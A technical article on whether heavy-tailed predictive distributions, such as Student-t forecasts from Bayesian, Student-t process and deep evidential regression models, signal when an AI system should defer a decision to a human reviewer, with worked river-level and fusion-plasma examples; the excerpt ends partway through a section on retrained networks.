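# Heavy-tailed predictive uncertainty as a signal for escalating AI decisions to humans

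## What a heavy-tailed prediction is, and how it could trigger human review

A machine-learning forecast has heavy-tailed predictive uncertainty when it assigns a small but real chance to results very far from the expected one. Engineers can use this property as a signal for escalation, which means passing a decision from the AI system to a person. The idea combines older statistical work on extremes, such as floods and insurance losses, with machine-learning research on deferral, or when a model should hand a case to a human expert. A person cannot check every case in a system that handles thousands a day, and the cases most worth checking are those where the result might turn out far worse than the typical forecast suggests. It is much less clear whether a heavy tail identifies those cases, and few published experiments have tested this directly.

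### Width and tail

An ordinary regression model predicts a quantity as a single number, such as 4.0 metres for tomorrow's peak river level. A probabilistic model outputs a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to all the possible outcomes for that one input. The survey *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* describes a common method, which is to train the network to output the parameters of a distribution instead of a single prediction. For a normal distribution, or bell curve, the network outputs two parameters, the mean and the standard deviation.

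The scale of a distribution is its width. The tail is the part far from the centre, and its shape is a separate matter from the width, since a bell curve stretched to twice its width is still a bell curve. Tail shape describes how fast the probability runs out as one moves outward. Under a normal distribution it runs out extremely fast. Usage of the term "heavy tail" varies, but in the narrow sense that matters for extremes, the probability falls only like a power of the distance:

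P(outcome lies farther than x from the centre) ≈ C · x^(−1/ξ)

Here C is a constant and ξ (xi) is the tail index. The tail is heavy when ξ is above zero, and it gets heavier as ξ increases. Doubling the distance divides the remaining probability by about eight when ξ = 1/3, but by two when ξ = 1. A river can't rise without limit, so a power law is always an approximation over the range that matters for the decision.

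Above a high enough level, the tails of most well-known distributions resemble members of a single family, so one number, called an index, can describe them. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare this result to the central limit theorem, which is a similar result for averages. In their account, a positive index gives a heavy tail, zero gives a light tail that decays exponentially, and a negative index gives a distribution with an upper limit.

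The Student-t is the most common heavy-tailed distribution in neural forecasting. It arises when someone estimates the spread of a normal distribution from few observations. Its density is proportional to (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where ν (nu) is the number of degrees of freedom. Small ν means a heavy tail, and ξ = 1/ν. The variance is ν/(ν−2), which is finite only when ν exceeds 2, and the distribution approaches the normal as ν grows (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Student distribution*).

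### Two forecasts with the same variance

Suppose two models forecast tomorrow's peak water level for the same river, both with a mean of 4.0 metres and a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. One forecast is a normal distribution, and the other is a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, scaled to have that standard deviation. The table gives the probability of an error larger than each distance, in either direction.

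| Error larger than | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation (0.25 m) | 0.317 | 0.182 |
| 2 standard deviations (0.50 m) | 0.0455 | 0.0405 |
| 3 standard deviations (0.75 m) | 0.0027 | 0.0138 |
| 6 standard deviations (1.50 m) | 0.000000002 | 0.0019 |

The first three Student-t values agree with those in *The infimum values of three probability functions for the Laplace distribution* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). For ν = 3, the chance of an error beyond k standard deviations is 1 − (2/π)[k/(1+k²) + arctan k], which gives the value at k = 6.

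At six standard deviations, the two forecasts' tail probabilities differ by a factor of about a million. If the levee overtops at 5.5 metres, only upward errors matter, so each probability halves, to about one in a billion under the normal forecast and about one in a thousand under the Student-t. In their survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) describe the usual rule for regression, which accepts a prediction when its estimated variance falls below a threshold. Because the two forecasts have the same variance, this rule treats them alike whatever the threshold. The rule fails for a Student-t with ν of 2 or less, which has no finite variance to compare with the threshold.

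Some other common scores rank the two forecasts in the wrong order. The 95 percent interval, the range that should contain the outcome 19 times in 20, is 4.0 ± 0.49 metres for the normal forecast and 4.0 ± 0.46 for the Student-t. A system that escalates wide intervals would therefore send the normal forecast to a person first. The table shows the same reversal for thresholds up to two standard deviations, where the heavy-tailed forecast is less likely to have an error beyond the threshold. Hu and colleagues' calculations show that this pattern extends beyond one comparison. Among all Student-t distributions with a whole-number ν of 3 or more, scaled to equal variance, ν = 3 has the lowest probability beyond two standard deviations and the highest beyond three.

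*Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) compared normal and Student-t outputs in Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights. It found that the Student-t produced narrower intervals, "indicating more confident predictions". That may be right, but a forecast with a narrow interval can still have a dangerous tail.

An exceedance probability, the chance that the outcome or the error passes a stated level, distinguishes the two river forecasts if the level is far enough out. The tail index also distinguishes them, but it is a poor score on its own because it doesn't measure width. A wide enough normal forecast can imply a greater chance of overtopping than a heavy-tailed one. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a normal forecast would put that chance at 0.00135, compared with 0.00095 for the Student-t in the example.

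### Randomness, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

A forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The alignment survey gives the example of a dozen networks that learned to bet on a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. They all bet on heads. Their agreement means that there is almost no epistemic uncertainty about the best bet, even though the odds on the next toss are still close to 50/50.

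The division between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model, by tracking more variables, may explain what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. For example, a river forecast without upstream gauges has to treat a surge from upstream as random.

Whether more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small example. Inputs come in two types, A and B. Labels for type A are independent coin flips, while a single hidden coin toss fixes the label of every B input. If all the training data are of type A, a million further A cases leave the uncertainty about B at one bit, but a single labelled B case removes it. So the standard definition, uncertainty that "more data could reduce", fails if "more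 data" means more of the same. This is rather encouraging for escalation, since a reviewer's verdict on a strange case may provide an observation that the ordinary stream of data never supplies.

Type B is an extreme example of an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that the training data did not contain. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that declines to predict for patients younger than any in its training set. Engelke and colleagues note that an input can also come from the same source as the training data and still lie far outside their range, because rare extremes eventually occur. Neural networks assume almost nothing about how the data arose, which helps them between training points but leaves their behaviour arbitrary beyond the training range. The review reports that AI weather models generalise less well than physics-based ones to record-breaking events,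 which are more extreme than anything in the training sample.

A network's uncertainty can stay low even far from its training data. Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points and then mapped its uncertainty over the whole plane. Uncertainty was very low almost everywhere, including far from both clouds, and was high only in a thin strip along the boundary between them. After they added artificial outliers to the training data, uncertainty was also high away from the clouds.

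A heavy tail in a forecast can come from either kind of uncertainty. Flood damage may follow a power law, in which case a well-informed model should predict a heavy tail even on familiar inputs. Or the model may have too little evidence to estimate the spread precisely. A tail may also be heavy only because the designer chose a Student-t output that trains better, in which case it indicates nothing about the input. *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* found that this choice generally improved predictions, and that the best results did not require the output distribution to match the noise in the data.

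### The path of a decision

In an escalation system, the model first computes a predictive distribution from an input, such as this morning's rainfall and gauge readings. A formula then reduces that distribution to one number, the escalation score, which could be the variance, an interval width or an exceedance probability. (Some scores instead measure only how far the input lies from the training data.) If the score exceeds a threshold, the case goes to a reviewer, who may accept the forecast, overrule it or ask for more measurements. Otherwise the model's decision stands. The river then peaks, and people bear the consequences of any mistake the model or the reviewer made.

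Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the machine's part as a pair of functions. One makes the prediction, and the other returns one to keep it or zero to give it up. Designers usually set the threshold for giving up a prediction on held-out data, which the model did not see in training. To send 5 percent of cases to people, they would set it at the 95th percentile of the held-out scores. This controls the reviewers' workload as long as new inputs resemble the held-out ones, but it doesn't ensure that the right cases are sent for review.

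The reviewer can vary from case to case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a system that computes a set of plausible labels for each image using conformal prediction, a method that sizes the set so that it contains the true label at a chosen rate. If the model is confident enough, the system accepts its answer. Otherwise, the system chooses an expert whose past record suits the labels in the set.

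*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) argues that the decision to hand a case to an expert should reflect the loss that would follow and how much better the expert would do, as well as the uncertainty. For example, a hydrologist with the same gauges and no better model would only add delay. Some decisions cannot wait for human review. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the example of collision detection in cars, where an uncertainty estimate can still inform the driver or trigger a fixed rule.

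Some evidence from medicine suggests that escalating uncertain cases to humans works. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, benchmarked a range of confidence and uncertainty measures and found that they let people and AI together outperform either alone. This supports escalation based on uncertainty in general, but doesn't show whether the shape of a tail adds anything to simpler scores.

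### Which tail?

Such a system contains three different tails, and it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

The outcome tail is the tail of the predictive distribution for a single input, as in the river example. If it is heavy, the forecast for that input could be wrong by a large amount.

The score tail is the upper end of the distribution of escalation scores across many familiar inputs, and it is used to set the threshold. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a power-law-type curve to the top 2 percent of anomaly scores from a calibration set, then uses the curve to find the level that about 1 percent of scores should exceed. The paper describes that 1 percent as a target, not a guaranteed false-alarm rate. A heavy score tail means that ordinary inputs occasionally produce very large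 scores, so a designer who wants very few false alarms has to set the threshold higher. A given score is then less alarming, which is nearly the opposite of what a heavy tail means in a single prediction.

The loss tail describes the largest losses across all decisions in a deployment. When it is heavy, a few cases can dominate the total loss. Under a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with ξ = 0.8, the largest 1 percent of losses make up about 40 percent of the total. The loss tail can be heavy even if every forecast is normal, because the stakes may differ enormously from case to case. For example, if a bank's model misjudges a thousand small loans and one vast one, the vast loan can dominate the bank's losses whatever distribution the model used.

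Many AI systems predict outcomes that have no tail. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and a language model chooses each word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. Labels such as "cat", "dog" and "fox" have no centre, so none of them can be far from it. Such a model is most uncertain when it gives every option equal probability. A fixed list of labels also has no option for an input that fits none of them. Wang and Aitchison imagine annotators who must label a picture of a radio as cat or dog and can only pick at random.

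For these systems, a designer has to define the tail over something else. The natural choice is the cost of a mistake, but that cost must vary without an obvious ceiling, as the amount lost to a missed fraud does. If each type of mistake has one fixed cost, the distribution stops at the largest one. The alternative is an internal score with no upper bound, such as an input's distance from the training data. A threshold on that score may work well, but it relies on the tail of the score and doesn't forecast how bad the outcome could be.

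Where an outcome tail does exist, its value as a trigger depends on whether a heavy tail marks an unfamiliar input and whether it appears where the harm is greatest. A heavy tail could equally reflect an outcome that is naturally prone to extremes, or a designer's preference for the Student-t. It also may not appear in the most harmful cases, because these often have few or no precedents in the data, leaving the model little or nothing from which to learn how heavy the tail should be.

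## How scarce evidence makes a prediction heavy-tailed

A forecaster who knows the mean and variance of a normally distributed quantity should predict a normal distribution. A forecaster who has to estimate both from a handful of observations should predict something with heavier tails, because the true variance may be much larger than the sample suggests. Bayesian statistics deals with this by averaging the forecast over all the parameter values θ that the data leave plausible, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* writes as

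p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, this integral is exactly a Student-t distribution. Its degrees of freedom ν reflect how many observations support the variance estimate, so fewer observations mean a heavier tail. In the standard models, ν depends on the number of observations in the whole data set, wherever the new input lies, so a heavy tail doesn't mark an unfamiliar input.

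### Averaging over the mean and the variance

The calculation needs a distribution over the two unknowns. The usual choice is the normal-inverse-gamma:

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

μ given σ² ~ Normal(γ, σ²/κ)

y given μ and σ² ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Here γ is the best guess at the mean, and β sets the general size of the variance. The other two parameters, κ and α, are evidence counts. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020), a network outputs all four parameters for each input. The paper interprets κ as the number of virtual observations that support the mean, and 2α as the number that support the variance.

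It is easiest to average over the mean first. For a fixed σ², the outcome y is the mean plus independent noise, so the two variances add:

y given σ² ~ Normal(γ, σ²(1 + 1/κ))

This is still a normal distribution. Not knowing the mean widens the forecast, by a lot if κ is small, but it doesn't make the tail heavy.

The average over the variance does. The inverse-gamma density is proportional to (σ²)^(−α−1) · exp(−β/σ²). Multiplying it by the normal density above gives, up to a constant,

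(σ²)^(−α−3/2) · exp(−B/σ²), where B = β + κ(y − γ)² / (2(1 + κ))

Integrating this over all positive σ² gives a constant times B^(−α−1/2). Dividing out the part that doesn't depend on y leaves

p(y) ∝ [1 + κ(y − γ)² / (2β(1 + κ))]^(−α−1/2)

The density of a Student-t with centre γ and scale s is proportional to [1 + (y − γ)²/(νs²)]^(−(ν+1)/2). The exponents match when ν = 2α, and the brackets then match when

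s² = β(1 + κ) / (κα)

The prediction's tails now follow a power law instead of the normal's exponential decay. This is because the inverse-gamma distribution of the variance also has a power-law tail, so very large variances are unlikely but not negligibly rare. A result far from the centre is then more likely to be an ordinary draw from a wider normal distribution than an extreme draw from one with the expected variance.

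Amini and colleagues, like many others, split the variance of a forecast into an aleatoric part, the expected σ², which equals β/(α − 1), and an epistemic part, the variance of μ, which equals β/(κ(α − 1)). Neither part measures doubt about σ² itself, which is also epistemic because more data would reduce it. Two forecasts with the same κ and the same expected σ² agree on both parts, even if their values of α differ greatly. Only the shape of the tail then shows which forecast rests on less evidence about the variance.

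### Three observations and a hundred and one

Suppose the forecaster has no prior information and uses the standard uninformative prior for this problem, a density proportional to 1/σ². After n observations with sample standard deviation S, the parameters are κ = n, 2α = n − 1 and β = (n − 1)S²/2. The forecast is a Student-t with n − 1 degrees of freedom and scale S√(1 + 1/n). *Dynamic Trees for Learning and Design* (Taddy, Gramacy and Polson, 2009) uses this forecast inside each cell of a regression tree, which divides the input space into boxes and fits a simple model in each.

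Suppose the sample standard deviation is 1. After 3 observations, ν is 2 and the scale is 1.15. The chance that the next result lies more than 6 from the mean is then about 3.5 percent. After 101 observations, ν is 100 and the scale is 1.005, and that chance falls to about 4 in 100 million.

Almost all of this difference comes from the distribution's shape. With a normal distribution of the same scale, 1.15, the chance would be about two in ten million.

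### Evidence counted over the whole data set

So far there has been no input x, only repeated observations of one quantity. Linear regression is the simplest model that adds one. With a single input, n training points and the same kind of uninformative prior, the forecast at x is a Student-t with

ν = n − 2

s² = r² · [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where x̄ is the average training input and r² is the estimated noise variance. The new input x appears in the scale but not in ν. With d inputs, ν becomes n − d − 1, which still doesn't depend on x.

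With 102 training points whose inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with r = 1, the scale is 1.005 at x = 0 and 1.41 at x = 10, far outside the data. The degrees of freedom are 100 at both. The chance of an error above 6 rises from about 4 in 100 million to about 5 in 100,000, so an exceedance probability does distinguish the two inputs. But the rise comes entirely from the larger scale, and a score based on the tail index would be the same for both. The formula also assumes that the straight line continues to x = 10. If the line bends, even the larger scale may be far too small.

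More flexible models behave the same way. A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with a kernel k(x, x′) that sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, replaced the normal with a Student-t. If the process starts with ν degrees of freedom, then after n observations the forecast at x has

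degrees of freedom = ν + n

variance = [(ν + D − 2) / (ν + n − 2)] · [k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)]

Here X denotes the training inputs and K the matrix of kernel values between them. D measures how large the deviations in the training outputs were compared with what the kernel implied, and it averages n if the model is right. Only the last bracket depends on x. It is small near the training data, and with the usual kernels it rises with distance until it levels off at k(x, x), the variance before any data.

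Shah and colleagues also prove an equivalence that explains why ν does not depend on location. Multiplying the whole covariance of a Gaussian process by one random factor, drawn from an inverse-gamma distribution, gives the same Student-t process. All inputs share that factor, so an observation anywhere helps to estimate it. In a river model of this kind, a thousand dry days would leave little uncertainty about the factor, even for the day of a flood. This inference is sound if the noise has one common scale, but that assumption is among the most doubtful on an unfamiliar input. As n grows, the forecast approaches a normal distribution everywhere, including places where the model has no data.

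In five regression tests, a Student-t process always gave held-out data a higher likelihood than a Gaussian process did, and it had a lower squared error in three. One test used 80 training points, so its forecasts had more than 80 degrees of freedom and nearly normal tails. The improvement there therefore probably came from the width of the forecasts, which a Student-t process adjusts to how surprising the training outputs were. *Bayesian Tensor Train Kernel Machines with Automatic Model Complexity Inference* (2026) describes a much newer method with the same structure, in which the degrees of freedom are the same for all inputs and the scale depends on the input.

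### Evidence counted near the input

Tail shape can flag novelty only if the model counts evidence locally, so that observations far from x add little or nothing to α. The simplest way is to use only the neighbours of x. Suppose a river model forecasts tomorrow's peak from past days with similar rainfall, and applies the uninformative-prior formula to those days alone. To isolate the effect of the number of days, we hold the sample standard deviation of their peaks at 0.25 metres. The table gives the chance of an error above 1.5 metres in either direction, under this forecast and under a normal forecast with the same scale.

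| Similar past days | ν | Chance of error above 1.5 m | Same scale, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | 0.00000004 | 0.000000002 |
| 21 | 20 | 0.00001 | 0.000000005 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.000000009 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.00000004 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.0000002 |

As the number of neighbours falls, the tail becomes heavier and the chance of a large error rises by a factor of almost a million, nearly all of it because the distribution changes shape. This behaviour suits an escalation system, but it depends on how "similar" is defined. A wider rainfall window includes more days, which makes the tail lighter without adding any information about today.

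A kernel can replace the hard window with weights wᵢ(x), which equal one for a training point at x and fall towards zero with distance. The counts then become

κ(x) = κ₀ + Σ wᵢ(x)

2α(x) = 2α₀ + Σ wᵢ(x)

where κ₀ and α₀ come from the prior. Vega-Brown, Doniec and Roy (2014), in *Nonparametric Bayesian inference on multivariate exponential families*, generalise local kernel estimation to Bayesian inference, and exact calculation is possible for any likelihood in the exponential family, which includes the normal. Far from all the data the weights vanish and ν falls to 2α₀. At that point the forecast has a tail that the designer chose. It can flag that the input is strange, but it contains no information about how extreme the outcomes there really are.

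Dividing the inputs into regions is less reliable. In the trees of Taddy and colleagues, ν depends on the number of training points in the box where x falls. The outermost boxes extend without limit, so an input far beyond the training data gets the same ν as one near the box's training points, and the same scale too if the box uses a constant mean. Mixtures of experts, which assign data to several sub-models, have a similar weakness. *Online Student-t Processes with an Overall-local Scale Structure for Modelling Non-stationary Data* (2023) sorts a stream of observations into clusters, each with its own scale and degrees of freedom. A sparse cluster can keep a heavy tail, but this helps only if the unfamiliar input is assigned to a sparse cluster.

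Neighbour counts have another problem when inputs have many dimensions, as images do, because almost every input is then far from every other. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, compress each input to a few learned features and fit a probability density to the compressed training data. The evidence n(x) is proportional to the density at x. Since a density must integrate to one, raising it around the training data lowers it elsewhere. For regression, the model sets

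κ = 2α = n_prior + n(x)

so its evidence count is also the ν of its forecast. Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the network and the density, n(x) goes to zero as the input moves off to infinity in almost any direction. They used n_prior = 1, so ν falls to 1 there, a tail so heavy that the distribution has neither a mean nor a variance.

Inputs far from the training data are the easiest to detect. One test left whole seasons out of a bicycle-rental data set and checked whether the model's epistemic uncertainty separated the missing seasons from familiar data. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the model scored 100 for inputs with wildly wrong numerical values, but 55 for winter, 28 for autumn and 23 for spring. The seasonal scores were still better than an ordinary ensemble's. The test measured epistemic uncertainty by either the evidence or the variance of the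 predicted mean. Ranking inputs by evidence is the same as ranking them by ν in this model, so the test comes close to testing tail shape. But the scale also changes with the evidence, and the results can't separate the two effects. The compression also makes the model miss some changes in its inputs. The paper's example is a network that classifies shapes and has no feature for colour, which would probably miss a change of colour.

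### Why an ensemble keeps normal tails

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points, and engineers often read disagreement among its members as epistemic uncertainty. If each of M members predicts a normal distribution, the combined forecast is their average:

p(y) = (1/M) · Σ Normal(y; μₘ, σₘ²)

This resembles the averaging that produced the Student-t, but the sum has only a few terms, so their variances have a maximum. Far enough into the tail, nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the member with the largest variance, so the tail falls as fast as that member's.

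Disagreement about the mean doesn't change this. Suppose two members both have a standard deviation of 1, and one predicts 0 while the other predicts 10. The combined forecast has a standard deviation of 5.1, so a variance threshold would probably catch it. But the forecast gives almost no probability to results well beyond the two predictions. The chance of a result more than three of its standard deviations from the centre is below one in a trillion trillion, compared with 0.0027 for a single normal with the same variance.

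Members with very different variances can add non-negligible probability at moderate distances, which may be enough for a particular decision. A power-law tail requires variances with no upper limit, as in the inverse-gamma average, or members that already have heavy tails.

Charpentier and colleagues instead combine their networks by adding up the evidence from each. If an input is unfamiliar to every network, the total stays near the prior and the tail stays heavy. But networks trained on the same data count the same observations several times, which should make the tail too thin on familiar inputs. Their results are partly consistent with this. On one benchmark, the calibration error rose from 2.0 for a single network to 5.5 for the ensemble, although on another it barely changed.

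### A fusion-plasma surrogate

A recent fusion research system gives an ensemble's predictions Student-t tails. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnets, a tall plasma can drift vertically into the wall, and the controller needs an estimate of how fast the drift would grow. The physics code that calculates this rate takes about three minutes per case. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to reproduce the code's answer in 35 milliseconds. The data came from a past machine, Alcator C-Mod, and from simulations of a newer one, SPARC.

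To estimate uncertainty, they trained five copies of the network from different random seeds and took the standard deviation of the five predictions. They converted this spread into intervals using a Student-t distribution with ν = 4, because the ensemble has five members. This is a standard correction for estimating a spread from five values, but ν here depends on the number of networks, not on how much plasma data lies near the input. A sixth network would raise it to 5 without any new observations. Since ν is the same for every plasma, the correction widens all the 95 percent intervals by the same factor, from 1.96 to 2.78 times the spread. Their order doesn't change, so a threshold on interval width would flag the same cases as a threshold on the spread.

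Kumar and colleagues used the spread to flag cases, and it worked fairly well. The mean error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the lowest spread and 18.3 in the quarter with the highest. The spread also rose with distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When they trained the ensemble on C-Mod alone and tested it on SPARC cases, a threshold at twice the average validation spread flagged 67 percent of those cases. When they trained it on both machines, the threshold flagged 12 percent.

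The fixed tail did not make the intervals reliable on unfamiliar plasmas. The 95 percent intervals contained the physics code's answer 94.1 percent of the time on C-Mod, but only 88.7 percent on the part of the SPARC data that required extrapolation.

Kumar and colleagues propose that a high spread should trigger cautious control, independent monitoring or, if time permits, the slow physics code. Control decisions made within tens of milliseconds leave no time for a person. The errors that matter most are misses, in which the network puts a fast-growing instability below the alarm level of 100 per second. On SPARC, it missed 5.8 percent of the fast-growing cases. Most of the misses had a raised spread, but in 11 percent of them the spread was less than 1.8 times the validation average, so the researchers rule out using the network as the only safety barrier.

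## Neural networks trained to output their own tails

A neural network can also output the evidence counts κ and α directly, without counting training points near the input. Amini and colleagues' deep evidential regression does this. The network's outputs define a Student-t forecast with ν = 2α, so each input gets its own tail. The training data don't include correct evidence counts, so the network has to learn them from outcomes alone. But outcomes don't determine κ, and the learned ν depends heavily on how noisy the data are and on a constant the engineer chooses. The method can still flag unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence for this comes mostly from the width of the forecast.

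### Four outputs and a two-part loss

The network's last layer has four units for each target: γ, κ, α and β. The centre γ can take any value. The other three must be positive, so their units apply log(1 + eᶻ), and the network then adds 1 to α. Adding 1 keeps ν above 2 and the tail index ξ below one half, so the network can never output a tail heavy enough to have infinite variance.

The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the Student-t density at the observed outcome. If r = y − γ is the residual and s is the scale, with s² = β(1 + κ)/(κα), it is

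L = log s + [(ν + 1)/2] · log(1 + r²/(νs²)) + c(ν)

where c(ν) depends only on ν. Training on this part alone gave overconfident forecasts, so Amini and colleagues added a penalty on evidence wherever the prediction is wrong:

penalty = λ · |r| · (2κ + α)

They would have preferred to pull wrong predictions towards a distribution with zero evidence, but the usual measure of distance between two distributions is undefined in that case. When they used a tiny amount of evidence instead, the results were extremely sensitive to the exact amount. The constant λ also needs tuning. If it is too small, the epistemic uncertainty outside the training range shrinks towards zero, and if it is too large, the uncertainty is inflated.

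The trained network gives the same two variances as before, β/(α − 1) for the aleatoric part and that amount divided by κ for the epistemic part.

The penalty acts only at training points, which are the only points with residuals. The network's output for an unfamiliar input therefore depends on how it extrapolates. In their reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues agreed that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on their experiments instead.

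### From a cubic curve to outdoor scenes

The simplest experiment used the curve y = x³ with normally distributed noise added. The network was trained on inputs from −4 to 4 and tested on inputs from −6 to 6. With the penalty, epistemic uncertainty was low inside the training range and grew outside it. On nine standard regression data sets, the method had the best likelihood or was statistically tied for it. However, its average error was sometimes larger than that of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the predictions vary.

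The harder test was estimating the distance to every point in a photograph. Amini and colleagues trained an evidential network with four outputs per pixel on more than 27,000 indoor images. They then compared its stated confidence with observed frequency on indoor scenes it had not seen. A 90 percent interval, for example, should contain the true distance about 90 percent of the time. The network's calibration error was 0.033, against 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. It also needed only one pass, which took 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 for an ensemble of five.

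They then gave the same networks images of outdoor driving and measured only whether uncertainty rose, so the calibration figures don't cover these unfamiliar scenes. Uncertainty did rise, and the evidential network detected the outdoor images about as well as the other methods.

The detection score was entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, averaged over each image. Entropy depends mainly on width. For a Student-t, it equals log s plus a term that depends on ν. Replacing a normal tail with the heaviest one this network can output, at ν = 2, raises entropy only as much as widening the forecast by 72 percent. Another group later reran the test with the original scripts and calculated entropy from the predicted standard deviation alone. The result is therefore evidence for uncertainty in general and hardly tests tail shape.

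### One forecast, many evidence counts

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) identifies a basic flaw in the loss. A Student-t distribution has three parameters (centre, scale and degrees of freedom), but the network outputs four numbers, so many combinations of κ and β give exactly the same forecast. The table shows three of these combinations, all with α = 2. Each describes a Student-t with ν = 4, scale 1 and variance 2.

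| κ | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

The likelihood is the same in every row, so the rows can't be told apart by fitting more data. Only the penalty differs, and it is always lower for a smaller κ. Minimising the loss fully would therefore drive κ to zero everywhere, even for inputs with plentiful data.

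In practice, training stops long before that, which is why the method works. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on the cubic problem, each from a different random start, and tracked their outputs during training. The penalty pushes κ down in proportion to the residual. Where a network was slow to fit the curve, the residuals stayed large for longer and κ fell further. Once the fit was good, κ changed slowly. The residuals in the first few passes over the data largely determined κ's final value.

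The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. This may be a useful clue, since a network may also learn sparsely covered regions slowly, but it isn't a count of observations. The aleatoric formula also failed, giving a standard deviation that peaked at about 0.7 when the true noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The scale s of the Student-t came close to 3.

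### Why ν settled near 4

The degrees of freedom don't have this ambiguity, because changing ν changes the forecast. Even so, Meinert and colleagues found that α settled near 2 across the training range, giving ν of about 4. The noise was normal, so the correct ν was effectively infinite. If ν were read as an evidence count, a value of 4 would mean that about four observations supported the variance, but the network had trained on 1,000 points.

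The loss explains this value. When the noise is normal, a Student-t with ν = 4 and a well-chosen scale fits almost as well as a normal distribution, with an average loss only about 0.03 higher per observation. Raising α would reduce that gap, but each extra unit of α adds λ times the average size of the residual to the penalty. With λ = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 3, this is about 0.024. The improvement in fit per unit of α falls to the same 0.024 at an α of about 1.9, so raising α further would increase the total loss.

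If the noise stays normal but its size changes, the same calculation gives a different ν. The best ν is about 9 when the standard deviation is 0.3, and it falls to its lower limit of 2 when the standard deviation is 30. A river model could therefore output much heavier tails after an engineer switched the data from metres to centimetres. Engineers usually rescale their targets before training, which removes the effect of units. But an input with noisy outcomes would still get a heavier tail than one with less noisy outcomes, even if the shape of the noise and the amount of data were the same.

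This makes ν poorly suited to signalling novelty. In the cubic experiment it was already about 4 on familiar inputs and could not go below 2 anywhere. A fall from 4 to 2 raises the chance of an error beyond six times the scale by a factor of about 7. When the count came from the number of similar past days, a fall from 100 to 2 raised the chance of such an error almost a millionfold. Neither Amini and colleagues nor Meinert and colleagues ranked inputs by ν, so even this narrow range may carry some information. But a low ν could also mean that the outcomes are noisy or that λ is large.

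### A repair that drops the tail

Meinert and colleagues proposed different readings of the same outputs. They take the scale s as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√κ as the epistemic uncertainty. They also divide the residual in the penalty by s, so that an error counts as large only in comparison with the local noise. Their simplest version of the loss replaces the Student-t with a normal distribution:

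L′ = log σ² + (1 + λκ) · r²/σ²

This version has no α, so the forecast no longer has a heavy tail. In a test with a narrow spike in the data and much noisier outcomes on one side of it, the original method reported more epistemic uncertainty on the noisy side, while the new loss gave a symmetric result. The new loss's results varied more between training runs on the cubic problem, and Meinert and colleagues think the original's stability outweighs its bias for most applications.

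The repair worked less well on photographs, where the new measure, 1/√κ, was less helpful than the original epistemic uncertainty. That original measure was nearly the same as the width of the Student-t. An ordinary network with a normal output also separated indoor from outdoor images by its standard deviation alone, so a heavy tail wasn't needed. The network separated them better after longer training, although its calibration got worse. Both kinds of network overestimate the width when they fit poorly, which seems to be why the outdoor scenes stand out.

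Meinert and colleagues still consider the method a valuable heuristic. They argue that if high uncertainty only causes the system to reject the model's decision and fall back on a person, the exact number matters less than whether it is high in the right cases. The method also needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Their argument is fair for a system that sends its most uncertain 5 percent of cases to reviewers, since that system only needs to rank cases by uncertainty. It doesn't cover a rule such as "escalate if the chance of overtopping exceeds one in a thousand", which requires an accurate probability.

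### Comparison with retrained networks

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) later measured how much epistemic uncertainty an evidential network should output, in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They drew 100 training sets from the same source and trained an ordinary network on each. Their reference was the spread of the 100 predictions at an input, which shows how much the prediction depends on the particular training set. An evidential network trained on only one of those sets should output about the same spread.

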